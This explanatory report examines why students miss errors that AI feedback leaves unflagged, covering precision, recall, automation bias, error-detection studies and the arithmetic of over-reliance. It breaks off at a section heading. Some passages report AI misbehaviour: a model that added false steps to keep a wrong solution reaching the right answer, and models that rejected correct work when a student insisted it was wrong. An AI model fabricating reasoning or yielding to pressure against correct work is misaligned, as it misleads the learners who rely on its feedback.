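# Over-reliance on AI feedback in student learning: why students miss the errors the AI did not flag

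## What an unflagged error is and when missing it counts as over-reliance

AI feedback is a hint, comment or mark that a computer program gives on a student's code, essay or problem solution. The program is now usually a large language model, which learned to write by training on huge amounts of text. Its feedback is often incomplete. An unflagged error is a mistake that the feedback does not mention or marks as correct. Students tend to fix what the feedback names and leave the rest, and it is then unclear whether they could have found more. Missing an unflagged error counts as over-reliance if the student would have found it by looking for themselves, but not if it was too hard for them to find.

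For example, a student in a data-analysis course might review a short program that someone else wrote. The program should use vaccination survey data to divide the number of vaccinated children who caught chickenpox by the number of vaccinated children who did not. Instead, it uses the column for age at vaccination rather than the number of doses, divides by all vaccinated children, including those who fell ill, and rounds the answer to five decimal places, although the assignment doesn't allow rounding. An AI hint next to the program points out the first two mistakes. The student reads the hint, agrees with it, and hands in a review that reports only those two.

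The student is fictional, but her mistakes come from real coursework. *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (Singh, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) describes a graduate course with a hint-writing task, in which a student finds the mistakes in someone else's wrong solution and writes a hint to help its author fix them.

Any part of the program may or may not contain a mistake, and the feedback may or may not flag one there, so there are four possibilities.

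| | The feedback flags a mistake | The feedback flags nothing |
|---|---|---|
| There is a mistake | Flagged error (the wrong column, the wrong denominator) | Unflagged error (the rounding) |
| There is no mistake | False alarm (a complaint about missing imports) | Correct pass (the line that loads the survey) |

The hint in the example contains no false alarm. It would contain one if it also flagged the missing import of pandas, the usual Python library for handling tables, because the exercise instructions are to assume that the import is already there.

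Two of these cells swap names depending on the research literature, because in statistics a "positive" is whatever the test looks for. An automatic grader looks for correct answers, so Li, Hsu and colleagues, in *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* (2023), call a wrong answer marked right a "false positive" and a right answer marked wrong a "false negative". An error detector looks for mistakes, so research on error detection calls a wrong answer that gets through a false negative. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor for LLM-based clinical AI* (2026) follows the detector's convention for medical software, calling an omission a false negative and a claim without support in the patient's data a false positive or "false alarm". A low false positive rate can therefore mean that few wrong answers are marked right or that few right answers are marked wrong. This report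 uses "unflagged error" and "false alarm" from here on because they mean the same thing under either convention.

### Silence and approval

The rounding mistake went unflagged because the hint did not mention it. It would also have gone unflagged if an automatic grader had marked the program "correct", since that mark would not have pointed the student to the rounding either. The mark would have been a false statement about her work, though, whereas a hint that lists only two other mistakes may contain nothing false.

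What AI feedback leaves out can still mislead a student. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people in conversation draw inferences from what the other side leaves unsaid, citing the philosopher Paul Grice. If a colleague looks over a program and mentions two problems, people naturally conclude that she saw no third. How reasonable it is for a student to conclude the same from an AI hint depends on what the tool offers. "Here is one thing to look at" implies nothing about the rest of the code. "Here is what is wrong with your program" comes close to implying a full list, and a closing line such as "everything else looks good" amounts to approval of the rest.

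In the course that Singh and colleagues describe, students with access to AI hints knew that the hints could be incorrect or incomplete and that it was their own job to check them. Students who have been warned this way have no good reason to assume their work is correct just because the AI didn't flag an error.

### Recall and precision

Recall is the share of the real errors in a piece of work that the feedback names. Precision is the share of the errors it names that are real. In terms of the table:

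- recall = flagged errors ÷ (flagged errors + unflagged errors)
- precision = flagged errors ÷ (flagged errors + false alarms)

The example hint names two of the three real mistakes and nothing else, so its recall is 2/3 and its precision is 2/2, or 100%. Adding the complaint about imports leaves recall at 2/3 but lowers precision to 2/3. Either number is easy to raise alone. Feedback that objected to every line of the program would have perfect recall but be close to useless, while feedback that named only the most obvious mistake would have perfect precision but a recall of 1/3. The naming problem applies here too, because a grading paper that counts correct answers as the positives may report recall for correct answers rather than for mistakes.

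Designers often have to trade precision against recall. *Towards Trustworthy AutoGrading of Short, Multi-lingual, Multi-type Answers* (2022) favours precision, on the grounds that students learn more from it. This is a serious argument, since low precision means finding errors where there are none, as *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) puts it in a review of human and machine feedback. But a student can test precision herself by checking whether each complaint holds, whereas to test recall she has to search the whole program for errors the hint left out, which is the work the hint seemed to save her.

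### Omission, commission and automation bias

The terms for how people respond to incomplete or wrong advice come from research on cockpits and control rooms. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA on people who work with automated aids, the psychologist Skitka distinguished two errors. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not signal it. A commission error is doing something wrong because the aid advised it, either without checking the advice or despite contradictory information. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) still uses this distinction.

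The student who leaves the rounding mistake out of her review has made an omission error. If the hint had wrongly flagged the imports and she had repeated the criticism to the program's author, she would have made a commission error. An error is unflagged if the feedback doesn't mention it, whether or not the student spots it, but she makes an omission error only if she misses it.

Explicit approval can fall into two categories in this scheme. If a student leaves a wrong answer unchanged because a grader marked it right, her mistake is an omission, since she missed a problem that the aid did not signal. But she also accepted a false verdict, so a researcher who counts accepted wrong outputs will include her mistake too.

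Both errors come from automation bias, the tendency to use an automated aid's output in place of one's own searching and checking. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe it as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it, and they include both overlooking problems and acting on wrong advice. In the example, the contradicting information is the line in the assignment that forbids rounding. The EU's AI Act also uses the term. Under the Act, as quoted in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), people who oversee high-risk systems should stay aware of the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output produced by an AI system". In education, Bulut, Beiting-Parrish and colleagues (2024), in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement*, give the example of a student who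 accepts a high grade from an AI system without asking whether the feedback is valid or whether she understands the material.

### When a missed error is over-reliance

Over-reliance is an act on a particular occasion, whereas automation bias is a tendency. Ibrahim and colleagues report that over-reliance is commonly defined as adopting a system's output when it is wrong, or delegating to the system when delegation is undesirable. They distinguish this from trust, which is an attitude. A student may trust a tool a great deal and still check its work because the assignment counts towards her degree. A student over-relies on AI feedback if she follows it, or leaves the checking to the AI, when her own checking would have done better.

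When researchers measure over-reliance, they can easily omit the part of the definition about leaving the checking to the AI. Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, gave students programming problems with AI recommendations, some of them deliberately flawed, and measured over-reliance as the percentage of misleading recommendations that a student followed. This is a clear measure of commission, which means following bad advice. By this measure, the student with the chickenpox program does not over-rely, because the hint gave her two sound pieces of advice and she took both. Ibrahim and colleagues note that descriptions of over-reliance often cover only commission. Pitts and colleagues also measure the opposite fault, under-reliance, in which a student rejects good advice. The student would under-rely if she dismissed the hint's correct remark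 about the denominator.

The other condition in the definition, that her own checking would have done better, is much harder to establish. Two students might hand in identical reviews that both miss the rounding. One normally compares the code with the assignment line by line and would have noticed the ban on rounding, but she skipped that step when given a hint. The other never checks code against the assignment and would have missed the rounding even without the hint, so only the first student over-relied.

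The two reviews don't show this, because the difference lies in what each student would have done without the hint. Studies of AI advice in other settings often avoid this problem by asking people for an answer first, then checking whether they change it after seeing the advice. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) points out that a student who is still learning may not have an initial answer.

The definition also excludes a beginner who could not have found any of the three mistakes herself and who reports two real ones from the hint. She may not have learned much about finding mistakes, though, which is a separate problem in a course.

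### Why omissions cost more in learning

An analyst at work checks a program in order to get it right. Fixing two errors out of three is better than fixing none, and a test or a colleague may still catch the rounding mistake. Missing a problem is far worse in some jobs, such as flying an aircraft, but even there the search is only a means to an end. An airline would gladly use a warning system that found every fault, even if it left the pilots nothing to look for.

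A programming course could not accept that trade-off, because finding errors is part of what it teaches. If the hint had named all three mistakes, the student's review would have been perfect, but she would have done no more searching than before. The rounding mistake is trivial, but it was the only one she had to find herself. When she missed it, she lost a little practice, and she probably also thought the review was complete.

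Exam grading ranks the errors the other way round. *Towards Fully Automated Exam Grading* (2026) treats an undeserved point as lenient at worst and the loss of an earned point as the harmful error. That rule is sensible for a fair exam, but in a practice exercise an undeserved point does more damage than the rule suggests, because it confirms a wrong idea when the student could have dropped it. Bulut and colleagues also worry that, in the long run, students who accept automated feedback without question may not learn to judge their own work.

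False alarms also harm students, because a student who believes one gives up something she had right. But she can at least see the AI's claim and dispute it.

### The assistance dilemma

Removing the hint may not solve the problem, because the student might then find nothing. Education researchers call the choice of how much help to give the assistance dilemma. According to LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma*, students who get little help have to build the knowledge themselves but may flounder and waste time. A lot of help gives them information they would not have produced alone, but they may engage less and remember less. The right amount depends on the learner, as *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) stresses, so no single setting suits a whole class. Language models make the choice harder because their help can include candidate content for what the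 student is supposed to produce, as *LLM Support for Mathematical Problem Posing* (2026) notes. In a review exercise, the student can copy the hint straight into the answer.

A teacher can vary when AI help is available as well as how much it reveals. Students can open on-demand help at any point in the task, but they get deferred help only after making an attempt alone. With deferred help, the student in the example would have had to read the program alongside the assignment once before getting any hints about where to look.

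## Why AI feedback leaves errors out

The hint on the chickenpox program might have left out the rounding because the model did not detect it or never received the assignment that forbids it. The model may also have drafted a comment about rounding that a filter removed as too doubtful, or the designers may have told the model to mention only the most serious problems. The student cannot tell which of these happened, because the hint is the same in every case.

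### Errors the model does not detect

Language models could solve school mathematics problems well before they could reliably find the mistake in someone else's solution. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) gave six models from 2024 many wrong solutions, divided into steps, and asked them to find the first wrong step. The best model was right 55% of the time on solutions to grade-school word problems and 43% on solutions to harder problems. Random guessing would have scored 18% and 10%, respectively.

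The researchers then also supplied the correct solution, which raised the best scores only to 64% and 50%. A correct solution is of limited help because the student may have approached the problem differently. In one example, the student takes six steps and introduces an unknown x, while the official solution takes three steps and has no x. Scores rose slightly, to 65% and 51%, when the model first corrected the mistakes in the student's own solution and then compared the two versions. One model tuned for solving mathematics problems did worse with this method. In one case, it left the student's wrong step unchanged and added false steps later so that the solution still ended at the right number.

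These scores measure whether a model can locate an error, which is harder than noticing one, sometimes much harder. A model that names step 5 when the first mistake is in step 4 fails the test, though a student might still find its comment useful. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (Zhang, Fu and Jin, 2026) reports that GPT-5 located the first error in under 8% of flawed solutions. In one of the paper's examples, a solution mixes up the signs of sine and cosine, and GPT-4 quotes the claim and explains why it is wrong. It failed because it called the step number 3, while the answer key, which counts from zero, called it number 2. A model that counts from one would fail this way every time, so the 8% figure does not show that GPT-5 overlooked the errors in the other 92%.

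AI models can also misread real pupils' work, especially when it contains mistakes. In *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath*, Lucy, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models released in 2025 on 2,030 images of handwritten school mathematics, using questions based on teachers' descriptions of the work. The models had most difficulty with questions about whether the pupil had made a mistake. Even on plain questions about what was on the page, they did worse when the work contained an error. Sometimes they described the work the pupil should have done. In one example, a pupil drew 12 squares where the right number was 9, and the model reported 9. For the four models that the researchers examined closely, 29% to 35% of the wrong answers about flawed work matched what pupils with correct work had drawn or written. Lucy and colleagues suspect the cause is the training data, which is mostly correct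 mathematics. The gap remained when one of the researchers redrew a sample of the work neatly, so messy handwriting does not explain it. Some models, however, reported errors in correct work more often than they overlooked real ones.

Current models do far better on clean work. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on engineering problems about the forces in a truss. Each worked solution contained one planted error, and a simulated student asked whether the work was correct. The models noticed the error and named the right step in 90.4% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the type of error. In most of the failures, the model gave the wrong step number. The models passed flawed work as correct in only 30 of 2,795 judgements, or about 1%.

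Apostolakis and colleagues call their results an upper bound. The solutions were typeset in numbered steps, with diagrams. Each had only one planted error, which was one of two kinds and was nearly always in the first or second step. A model that stopped checking after finding one error would therefore not have missed any others.

Errors are also harder to detect when they are gaps in an argument. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted subtle flaws, such as a lemma used without justification, in 48 solutions to competition problems. None of 20 models matched the experts' grades as closely as two experts matched each other. Few students write olympiad proofs, though, and human graders miss errors too. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) found that when two human graders disagreed about a proof,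 it was often because one had missed an error. When the model disagreed with them, it had often found the mistake but marked it more harshly.

### Standards the model does not have

Rounding to five decimal places is valid Python, but it is a mistake in the chickenpox program because the assignment rules it out. A model given only the code lacks the information needed to identify this mistake.

Language teaching offers a clearer case because researchers can change the information a model is given about the task while keeping everything else the same. *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind* (Šekrst and Kovačić, 2026) tested six models on 20 sentences based on the errors of biotechnology students learning professional English. Fifteen contained grammatical errors, and every model corrected at least 97% of them. The other five were grammatical but used everyday phrases instead of professional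 terms, such as "fat-liking colored substance" for a lipophilic pigment. Given a general request to find and explain all errors, GPT-4o made only minor style changes to the sentence containing that phrase, so a student would have had no reason to think the phrase was unsuitable.

The researchers then told GPT-4o that the sentences came from a food science course, with lessons on lycopene, and asked it to pay attention to terminology and register. The number of unsuitable terms it found rose from 4 (21%) to 17 (89%). The model evidently had the vocabulary already but had not been told that these sentences called for it. The experiment is tiny, with five sentences and 19 terms (18 in some of the paper's counts), so the exact percentages mean little. Larger and newer models needed the instruction less, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro found 79% of the terms from the general request alone.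 But an instructor who knew the field wrote the successful prompt, and a student who doesn't yet know that her discipline has a special register is unlikely to ask the model to check for it.

AI feedback on essays has a similar problem. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) reviews earlier research in which models tended to concentrate on grammar while experts commented on ideas and knowledge, especially when the model had no explicit rubric. In *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026), instructors pointed out conceptual errors in 15.0% of their comments and language models in 4.8% to 7.4%. Part of that difference may be due to length, since the instructors' comments were more than twice as long. *Evaluation of Large Language Models' educational feedback in Higher Education* (2026) tested seven models with a deliberately generic request of the kind a teacher might make. All seven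 praised the student in every text, and none pointed out errors in more than 14% of them. That figure doesn't measure recall, because it doesn't account for how many errors there were to find.

Missing context also produces false alarms. In *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* (2026), the most common faults in poorly rated feedback were fixes for an outdated version of the technology (12 cases) and criticism of code that followed the course's examples (12 cases). In 7 other cases, the model identified no errors in a program that was failing its tests.

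### Comments that a filter holds back

Even when a model detects an error, the student may never be told about it. Suppose the programs from one class contain 20 errors. The model drafts 24 comments and gives each a confidence score. Sixteen of the comments each describe a different error, and the other 8 are false alarms. The designers can show students all the comments or only those that score above a threshold.

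| Rule | Comments shown | Real errors named | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show everything | 24 | 16 | 67% | 80% |
| Medium threshold | 16 | 14 | 88% | 70% |
| Strict threshold | 10 | 10 | 100% | 50% |

Under the strict rule, students never see a false alarm, so the tool will seem very reliable. But they aren't told about 10 of the 20 errors, because the model missed 4 and the filter held back the other 6.

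A validation step has the same effect, except that a comment must pass a test instead of reaching a score. PyFiXV, which Phung and colleagues built in 2023 to explain syntax errors in Python, is an early example. It checked each explanation before showing it, and teachers could choose how strict the check was. *CodeStylist* (2026) mentions a later kind of system in which a strong model writes the feedback and a second step simulates whether it would help a student. If a comment fails this check, the safe course is to show nothing, even though some rejected comments will be right.

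Designers accept some missed errors because false reports could waste hours of a beginner's time. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* summarises a study of how well two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, detected three typical errors in students' concurrent Java programs. Recall was often close to 100%, but precision never rose above 44%, so more than half of the reported errors did not exist.

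Some current models still reject correct work when a student insists it is wrong. Apostolakis and colleagues also gave the models correct solutions, each with a message from the student insisting there was a mistake and asking where it was. Gemini 4 Argon wrongly rejected the solution in 1.6% of the problems it had solved itself, and GLM-5.3-Flash did so in 50.0%, even though GLM-5.3-Flash had found more than 90% of the planted errors. A high detection rate is therefore weak evidence of good feedback unless the false alarm rate is also reported. Apostolakis and colleagues did not test correct work with a neutral question, so their results don't show the models' precision in ordinary use.

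### Tutors that name only the main problem

Some AI tutors leave errors out on purpose. Gohr, Lawn and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics*, built an assistant that comments on first-year students' proofs at Imperial College London. They argue that a student with several real errors may sometimes learn more from a tutor who picks out the most fundamental misunderstanding and helps her avoid it next time. They also instruct their model not to be too critical of good solutions with superficial errors.

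This is reasonable teaching, and many human tutors do the same, but it depends on choosing the right problem. *SEFORA* (2026), which compares AI comments on college essays with instructors' comments, finds that models struggle to produce the comments instructors would emphasise. Writing more comments did not help, since the number of comments was the main reason for poor agreement with the instructors.

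An omitted error matters less when the student has another chance to find it. Heickal and Lan (2026), in *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming*, told their model to "Focus on one important issue" in each hint. Students could resubmit without limit, and the instructor's tests ran on every submission. A student who fixed the named problem but still had another would normally see a test fail and might then get a second hint. Essays and written proofs have no such tests, so if a student hands one in after a single round of comments, any errors the tutor saved for later remain.

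### Audits of feedback quality

Several research groups have audited AI feedback from real courses, mostly with reassuring results. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, examined a mock exam in introductory statistics at the University of Munich. Seventy students worked through up to 38 exercises each, and GPT-4 commented on their answers using the lecturers' solutions and scoring guidelines. One of the researchers, who also grades the real exam, read all 2,389 comments and checked for anything wrong, misleading or confusing. In the final count, 167 comments (6.99%) were faulty. For example, GPT-4 marked students' answers of 0.3021 euros as wrong because the correct answer was 30 cents.

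Comments on wrong answers were faulty about 11% of the time, compared with under 3% for comments on right answers, so the feedback was less reliable for the students who needed it most. The true overall rate may also be somewhat higher than 6.99%, because the second researcher checked only the comments that the first had marked as faulty. Any faulty comments the first researcher missed were counted as error-free, which is the same kind of omission error that students make.

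Heickal and Lan's classroom study, whose dataset is called PROGFEED, covers 215 students in an introductory Python course in autumn 2025. When a submission failed, the student was randomly assigned a hint in words, a test case meant to expose the fault, or no AI feedback. GPT-4o-mini wrote the feedback. The researchers had a stronger model, GPT-4.1, judge 442 of the hints, and it labelled 92.5% helpful, 5.4% vague and 2.0% incorrect. Only 66% of the test cases were valid, meaning that the student's program failed them and a correct program passed. Another 24% failed the correct program too, and 10% exposed no fault. Tests in that last group might mislead a student without her noticing, because her broken program passes them.

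Ratings of this kind also depend heavily on what the rater looks for. In *Beyond Final Answers* (Gupta, Reddig and colleagues, 2025), evaluators posed as algebra students in conversations with several older ChatGPT models. The evaluators rated 90% of the conversations as good tutoring, but only 56.6% were free of mistakes.

None of these figures is a recall rate. An auditor who reads only the comments can count flagged errors and false alarms, but not the errors the AI missed, which appear only in the student's work. The hint on the chickenpox program would pass such an audit because both of its remarks are correct and useful.

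To measure recall, someone has to list the errors independently of the feedback. Apostolakis and colleagues planted the errors, which makes the count exact but the errors artificial. The teachers in Lucy and colleagues' study described real pupils' mistakes. But teachers can miss errors too, and any that both the teacher and the model miss make recall look higher than it is. Programming courses can use tests, but these catch only the faults that someone thought to test for.

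### When omissions become rare

Models have improved since 2024, but the 2024 and October 2026 results come from different tasks, so the difference between them doesn't measure by how much. On introductory problems with tidy solutions and a single clear error, the best models now rarely miss the error. Nobody has shown the same for handwritten work with several mistakes that interact. Better detection also doesn't help when the model lacks the assignment sheet, a strict filter removes feedback, or the model has been told to name only one issue. And students often don't get the best model. Heickal and Lan chose GPT-4o-mini because a stronger model would have cost too much for a class of that size.

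Students may also check their work less when a tool misses fewer errors. If it misses two errors in five, a student who searches for herself will often find something and learn that searching is worthwhile. If it misses one in twenty, she can search many times and find nothing. Suppose a class's work contains 100 errors. A weak tool flags 60, and students who have learned to distrust it find half of the other 40, leaving 20. A strong tool flags 95, and students who have stopped looking find none of the remaining 5. The work has far fewer errors left with the strong tool, but the students find none themselves instead of 20.

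The numbers are invented, and students may not behave like this. They do seem confident that they could catch a mistake. Apostolakis and colleagues cite a survey of a statics course at Boston University in which 84.2% of students agreed, at the end of the semester, that they could judge whether an AI solution was correct, though the survey did not test this ability.

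## How to tell over-reliance from errors that are hard to find

Any count of the unflagged errors that students miss will include some they would have missed without AI. To find out how many, researchers have to give the same errors to students who don't see the feedback.

Students miss many errors even without AI feedback. In *Decoding Logic Errors*, MacNeil, Leinonen and colleagues (2023) gave 964 students in a first-year C programming course three short functions and asked them to list any errors. When a function contained a planted bug, such as a loop that read past the end of a list, the students found it 34.5% of the time. GPT-4 found 99.2% of the bugs, but it also reported problems in more than half of the functions that had none. If students in another course missed two thirds of the errors an AI hint left out, they would be doing about as well as this class did with no hints.

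### Errors that are hard for AI and errors that are hard for students

Errors that a good model misses are probably harder than average for students to find too. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared how 21 models answered medical, English and SAT exam questions with how difficult those questions were for real test-takers. Of the third that people found easiest, at most 1.3% were answered incorrectly by more than half of the models.

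But the rank correlation between difficulty for models and difficulty for people was only 0.13 to 0.39, depending on the exam, where 1 would mean identical rankings. These figures also come from exam questions, and finding a mistake in someone else's work may be different from answering an exam question. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI scoring of short answers, found that models do not reliably grade worse on the questions where human graders disagree.

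The rounding mistake in the chickenpox program may be easier to find for students, who only have to read one line of the instructions, than for a model without the assignment sheet. Researchers therefore have to measure how often students find unflagged errors unaided, rather than assume that these errors are hard or easy to find.

### The same errors with and without the feedback

Suppose researchers randomly divide a class into two groups that review the same faulty programs, one with AI hints and one without. An error counts as unflagged for both groups if the hints leave it out. If both groups find 30% of the unflagged errors, those errors were hard to find and the hints did no harm. If the group without hints finds 30% and the group with hints finds 10%, the hints caused a drop of 20 percentage points.

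Over-reliance is harder to tell from errors that are hard to find when students get feedback on their own essays, because no two essays contain the same errors. Researchers can still generate feedback on every essay and withhold it from a randomly chosen half of the students. If the class is large enough, the errors the AI did not flag will then be similar, on average, in both halves.

The usual measures of over-reliance don't make this comparison. One is to count how often people accept incorrect AI advice, which fits the definition in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), but the count doesn't show what they would have done without the advice. Ibrahim and colleagues describe other studies that compare the accuracy of people who have AI help with that of people who work alone. These studies have a baseline, but they combine the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. *Monitoring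 Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) comes closer to what a classroom study needs, because it classifies AI advice by whether it is better or worse than the answer the person would have reached alone.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) records people's own answers before they see the AI's, then measures how often those who disagree with the AI switch to its answer. In a review exercise, this method would detect over-reliance in a student who listed the rounding mistake and then deleted it after reading the hint. It would miss a student who looks for errors only when she has no hint, because she has to make her first attempt without one.

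### The arithmetic

Five numbers describe what happens:

- r is the share of the errors that the feedback flags (its recall).
- a is the chance that a student with feedback takes up a flagged error.
- c is the chance that a student with feedback finds an unflagged error.
- n is the chance that a student without feedback finds one of the errors that the feedback would have flagged.
- b is the chance that a student without feedback finds one of the errors that it would have left out.

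The share of all errors that students find is then

- with feedback: r·a + (1 − r)·c
- without feedback: r·n + (1 − r)·b

The loss from over-reliance, as a share of all errors, is (1 − r)(b − c).

For example, if r = 0.8, a = 0.9, n = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1, students would find the following numbers of errors out of 100.

| | 80 flagged errors | 20 unflagged errors | All 100 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
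| Without feedback | 48 (60%) | 6 (30%) | 54 |
| With feedback | 72 (90%) | 2 (10%) | 74 |

The feedback raises the share of all errors that students find from 0.54 to 0.74, but the share of unflagged errors they find falls from 0.3 to 0.1. Students find 24 more flagged errors and 4 fewer unflagged ones.

A study that lacks b might compare c with the overall unaided rate instead. The gap would be 0.54 − 0.10, or 44 points, but only 20 of those points are due to the AI. The other 24 arise because the unflagged errors were harder to begin with. The same comparison can also understate the harm. If n were 0.5 and b were 0.7, the overall unaided rate would still be 0.54 and the gap still 44 points, but the real drop would be 60.

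The difference b − c is an average for the group, so it can't show which students over-relied. It may also understate the loss, because some students may find an unflagged error when the hint deals with other errors and leaves them more time. In a timed exercise, students may also miss errors because reading a long hint used up their time. The hint would have caused that loss too, but not through the students' trust in the AI.

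### When help lowers the total

Feedback changes the share of errors found by r(a − n) − (1 − r)(b − c), which is the gain on flagged errors minus the loss on unflagged ones. The total therefore falls when

(1 − r)(b − c) > r(a − n).

If students with feedback do better on flagged errors and worse on unflagged ones, this is the same as

r < (b − c) ÷ [(a − n) + (b − c)].

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 0.4. If the other rates stayed the same, students would do worse with the feedback than without it only if it flagged fewer than 40% of the errors. At r = 0.8 the total can't fall, because even students who found no unflagged errors would lose only 6 errors in 100 and gain 24. In practice the other rates would change with r, since a weaker tool would probably miss easier errors and students might trust it less.

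Strong students have less to gain from AI feedback. Suppose a student would find 88% of the flagged errors and 50% of the unflagged ones by herself. With feedback, she does no better than the average student in the example, who acts on 90% of the flagged errors and finds 10% of the unflagged ones. The share of all errors she catches falls from about 80% to 74%, even though the same feedback helps the class as a whole.

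*How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini, 2013) examines computer prompts for people who read breast X-rays. The prompts made no difference on average, but they helped weaker readers and hindered stronger ones. An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (2002), describes a reliability model of this kind of tool based on the correlation between human and machine failures. If people and the machine miss the same cancers, using both gives less protection than their separate error rates suggest.

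### A large study of people who check AI output

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) compared people's accuracy with and without AI help, then looked separately at the questions the model got wrong. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters on 3,957 questions. Some questions asked whether an AI system's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task, and others tested facts or reasoning.

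Raters worked alone or with one of two kinds of help. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggested up to three answers, each with a short reason, in random order. In the second, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones and filled in its high-confidence answers, which the rater could edit.

| | Suggested answers | Smaller questions |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
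| Questions the model got wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Questions the model got right | up 7.3 points | up 11.5 points |

The overall figures barely moved, yet with both kinds of help people corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes.

The formulas apply to these results if we treat a question Sonnet answered correctly as a flagged error and one it answered incorrectly as an unflagged error. Sonnet answered 65.3% of the questions correctly, so r is 0.653. The other figures imply that n is about 0.76 and a about 0.84. The suggested answers therefore raised people's overall accuracy by about 4.8 points on the questions Sonnet got right and lowered it by about 5.6 points on those it got wrong, hence the small overall drop.

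The questions that Sonnet got wrong were also much harder for people. Without help, people answered 37% of them correctly, compared with about 76% of the other questions. With help, people answered 20.6% of the questions Sonnet got wrong correctly, a drop of 16 points. Comparing that 20.6% with the unaided score on all questions, 62.5%, would overstate the effect of the help as a drop of 42 points.

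In one case, an AI trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips and then mentioned the tips in its report to its manager. All three people who worked alone correctly said the report was not deceptive. The three raters who saw Sonnet's suggestions all called it deceptive, even though the suggestions included the correct answer. They chose the wrong suggestion despite being less confident than the people who worked alone.

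The raters were paid to rate AI output. They were not students in a course and had no particular reason to want to learn from the task. The percentages in the table are committee scores, which take the most common answer among three raters as the human answer. Individual raters showed a similar pattern, with drops of 12.6 and 10.8 points on the questions the model got wrong when the eight datasets are weighted equally.

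Shi and colleagues call their comparisons observational. They ran each condition as a separate study, and it is unclear from their records whether they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They also sorted the questions by the answer the model gave when tested alone, which was not always the advice that raters saw. On two datasets, the tested model could search the web but the assistant could not, so some of the advice was wrong on questions the model had answered correctly in testing.

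Many of these raters saw a wrong answer with a reason attached, whereas a student given an incomplete hint sees nothing about the error it leaves out. The robot tasks are closer to looking for errors, because a rater who approves an unsafe plan has missed a problem. Accuracy on unsafe plans described in detail fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with suggested answers and 84.9% with smaller questions, while accuracy on safe plans rose.

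### Help that causes no loss

The same comparison can also provide evidence against over-reliance. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a test on 122 questions about which the model had low confidence. A form of assistance called "Top-2" raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right. Where the model was wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could easily be due to chance, so there is no sign that the assistance made them do worse on those questions.

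*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found a similar result in fact-checking when people saw the evidence the model had gathered but not its verdict. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the model was right and stayed about the same where it was wrong (61.5% without the evidence and 64.0% with it). Without help, people's accuracy on the two sets of questions differed by about 10 points, compared with about 40 in Shi and colleagues' study. Researchers therefore can't use a correction for difficulty from one task on another.

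In an older study, *Spelling and grammar checkers*, 65 students revised two essays with planted mistakes, one with the checkers on and one with a dictionary. The checkers helped them fix surface errors and did not reduce their other revisions, including changes to content, which the checkers could not flag. Students may have kept looking because they knew that a spelling checker does not check content. A language model that comments on a whole essay has no such obvious limit.

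### What a classroom study must record

Classroom studies often leave out the most important number, which is how often students miss the same error without AI feedback. Singh and colleagues, for instance, report that most students with AI hints missed the rounding mistake, but give no rate for students without hints.

Good feedback also leaves few errors unflagged, so a study needs more students than its designers might expect. If each student meets one unflagged error, researchers need about 62 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 30% to 10% in the share who find it, at the usual 5% significance level. If only one student in four meets such an error, they need about 250 in each group. They can avoid needing the larger groups by choosing hints they already know to be incomplete.

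Small differences in procedure can also reverse a result. In Shi and colleagues' early data, each question in one dataset had about seven answers from people without help and about three from people with help. Voting is more accurate with more answers, so working alone looked better than it was. On another dataset, their software discarded 25.8% of the unaided answers because of their format, but only 0.08% of those from people who worked through smaller questions. The researchers corrected both problems before their main analysis.

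A sound classroom study should record:

- every error in the work, listed independently of the AI feedback
- which of those errors the feedback flagged, including feedback that the researchers generated but withheld
- which errors each student found, in randomly assigned groups with and without feedback
- correct work that students reported as wrong, since a student who objects to everything will find every error
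- whether each student opened the feedback, and how long she spent on the task
- missing or unusable answers in each group, with the same scoring rules for both

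## What students do when a wrong answer is marked right

When a grader marks a wrong answer right, it approves the error as well as failing to flag it. Two classroom studies, one in a university programming course and one in eighth-grade science lessons, recorded what students did after this happened. They show how differently students treat errors the tool passes and errors it catches. Neither study had a group without feedback, so they can't show how many of the errors students would have found by themselves.

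### A grader for explanations of code

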